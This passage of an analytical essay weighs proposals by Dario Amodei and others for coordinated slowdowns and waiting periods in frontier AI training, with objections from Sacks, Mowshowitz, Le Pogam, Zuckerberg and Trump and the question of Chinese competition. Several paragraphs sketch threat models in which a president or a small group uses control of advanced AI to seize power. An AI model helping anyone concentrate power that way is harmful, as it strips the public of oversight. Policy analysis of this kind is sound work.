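UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok defends the companies, arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas this argument is public. Amodei's essays are public, but the public saw the draft bill only because someone leaked it.

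A waiting period might weaken the leader's position. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, the leading company has to wait, while the company behind it may not. That would help Google overtake Anthropic, but it would do little for a start-up that cannot afford to build a frontier model.

Commercial motives don't settle whether the policy is good. Sacks also says that the companies want to slow down because they could face huge lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. If so, their interests partly match the public's. But a company would stop benefiting from the delay once it had avoided its own losses, and the public might need a longer one.

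### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Anyone who wanted to control the launch would value the power to block training. A president could use it to stop every company except a favoured one, and the result might be a power-dominated launch that looked like safety regulation.

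Amodei wants the authorities to follow a defined administrative process, which would presumably let a blocked company appeal. The process would be safer still if the agency had to publish its reasons, apply the same thresholds to government projects and get a court's approval for a long ban. Without an agency, however, a chief executive decides whether to train a dangerous model, and outsiders have even less control over that decision.

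Sacks has compared federal testing to a queue at the motor vehicle office and predicts that China will win while American models wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He was attacking an earlier proposal for testing before release, but his comparison also applies to Amodei's second principle. It applies less well to the waiting period, because a company could sell a new model to customers while waiting to use the model for research.

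### Rivals that carry on

The companies kept releasing models after their leaders endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The companies may still have slowed training, since a model released in November may have been ready earlier. But new products bring in revenue for larger training runs and put pressure on competitors to respond.

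Holding back releases isn't always safer. If Anthropic used a model internally while withholding it from everyone else, the company would have the kind of exclusive access that could help a small group seize power. Delaying internal use too, as Anthropic did with one model, reduces that danger. So does letting independent evaluators use the model before release.

Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. He wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. The company has therefore been willing to give up some of its lead, despite its February policy.

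Chinese competition is harder to deal with, because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index that Hot Air cites, though a single index may not reflect larger gaps in research or hacking. If each new model doubles the speed of research and American companies wait 60 to 90 days after each one, they lose 30 to 45 days per generation. A six-month lead would then last only four to six generations if Chinese companies keep up their pace.

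Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips and to data centres abroad. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the United States can manage the risk. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by warning against fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a Cold War playbook. The two governments have since discussed AI but have not yet agreed on a shared limit.

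Mark Zuckerberg refused to join a coordinated slowdown, even one among only American companies. He argued that competition and legal liability already give each lab a reason to train its models safely, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for security reasons without asking others to do the same, and it used most of its computing power for products rather than for self-improving AI.

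Zuckerberg is right that a company can take precautions alone. But lawsuits can't compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them, and a company may take fewer precautions if each one reduces its lead. Meta's own chief scientist had signed the July statement, which describes that pressure. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep liability but think it isn't enough without regulation.

Trump's refusal was a bigger obstacle, because the companies needed both a law and an antitrust exemption from the government. He called the warnings a hoax, argued that slowing down would help China, and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. That last claim will alarm someone worried about a power-dominated launch, since the president is one of the people who might misuse the technology. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious"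 of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

### Whether the measures are too weak

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's legislation but thinks the first three principles lack force. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate, so persuading every company to match it would not make superintelligence safe. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or of how the company would find out that it couldn't.

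Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant developer. If Amodei thinks it would, his disagreement with supporters of a halt is about enforcement. If he thinks it would not, he should defend his confidence in safety directly, because the argument about rivals would no longer apply.

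Häggström compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the danger lies at an unknown level of capability that nobody will recognise before reaching it. It is less persuasive if researchers can learn from each new model, because moving slowly then helps them find the danger. Amodei is relying on the second possibility, but a 14-day wait gives researchers very little time to learn.

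### How far the companies have slowed together

In 2026, Anthropic postponed a major training run and OpenAI paused its most capable models, though both had close rivals and neither waited for everyone else to stop. This counts against the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. But the companies chose delays short enough to remain close to the front, and each expected some benefit from better security.

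The AI companies have barely tested whether competitors can slow down together. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But hiring evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress. OpenAI says it still makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A proper test would require at least two rivals to accept the same limit, let outsiders check that they comply, and keep to it when one of them could gain by breaking it.

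No such limit was in force on 4 December 2026. Anthropic still planned to begin pretraining its next model in January if it was satisfied with its security and alignment work. Its 14-day wait was still an experiment, and the 60-to-90-day wait was a proposal to Congress. OpenAI had not published thresholds for its capability limits, and the White House accord was voluntary.
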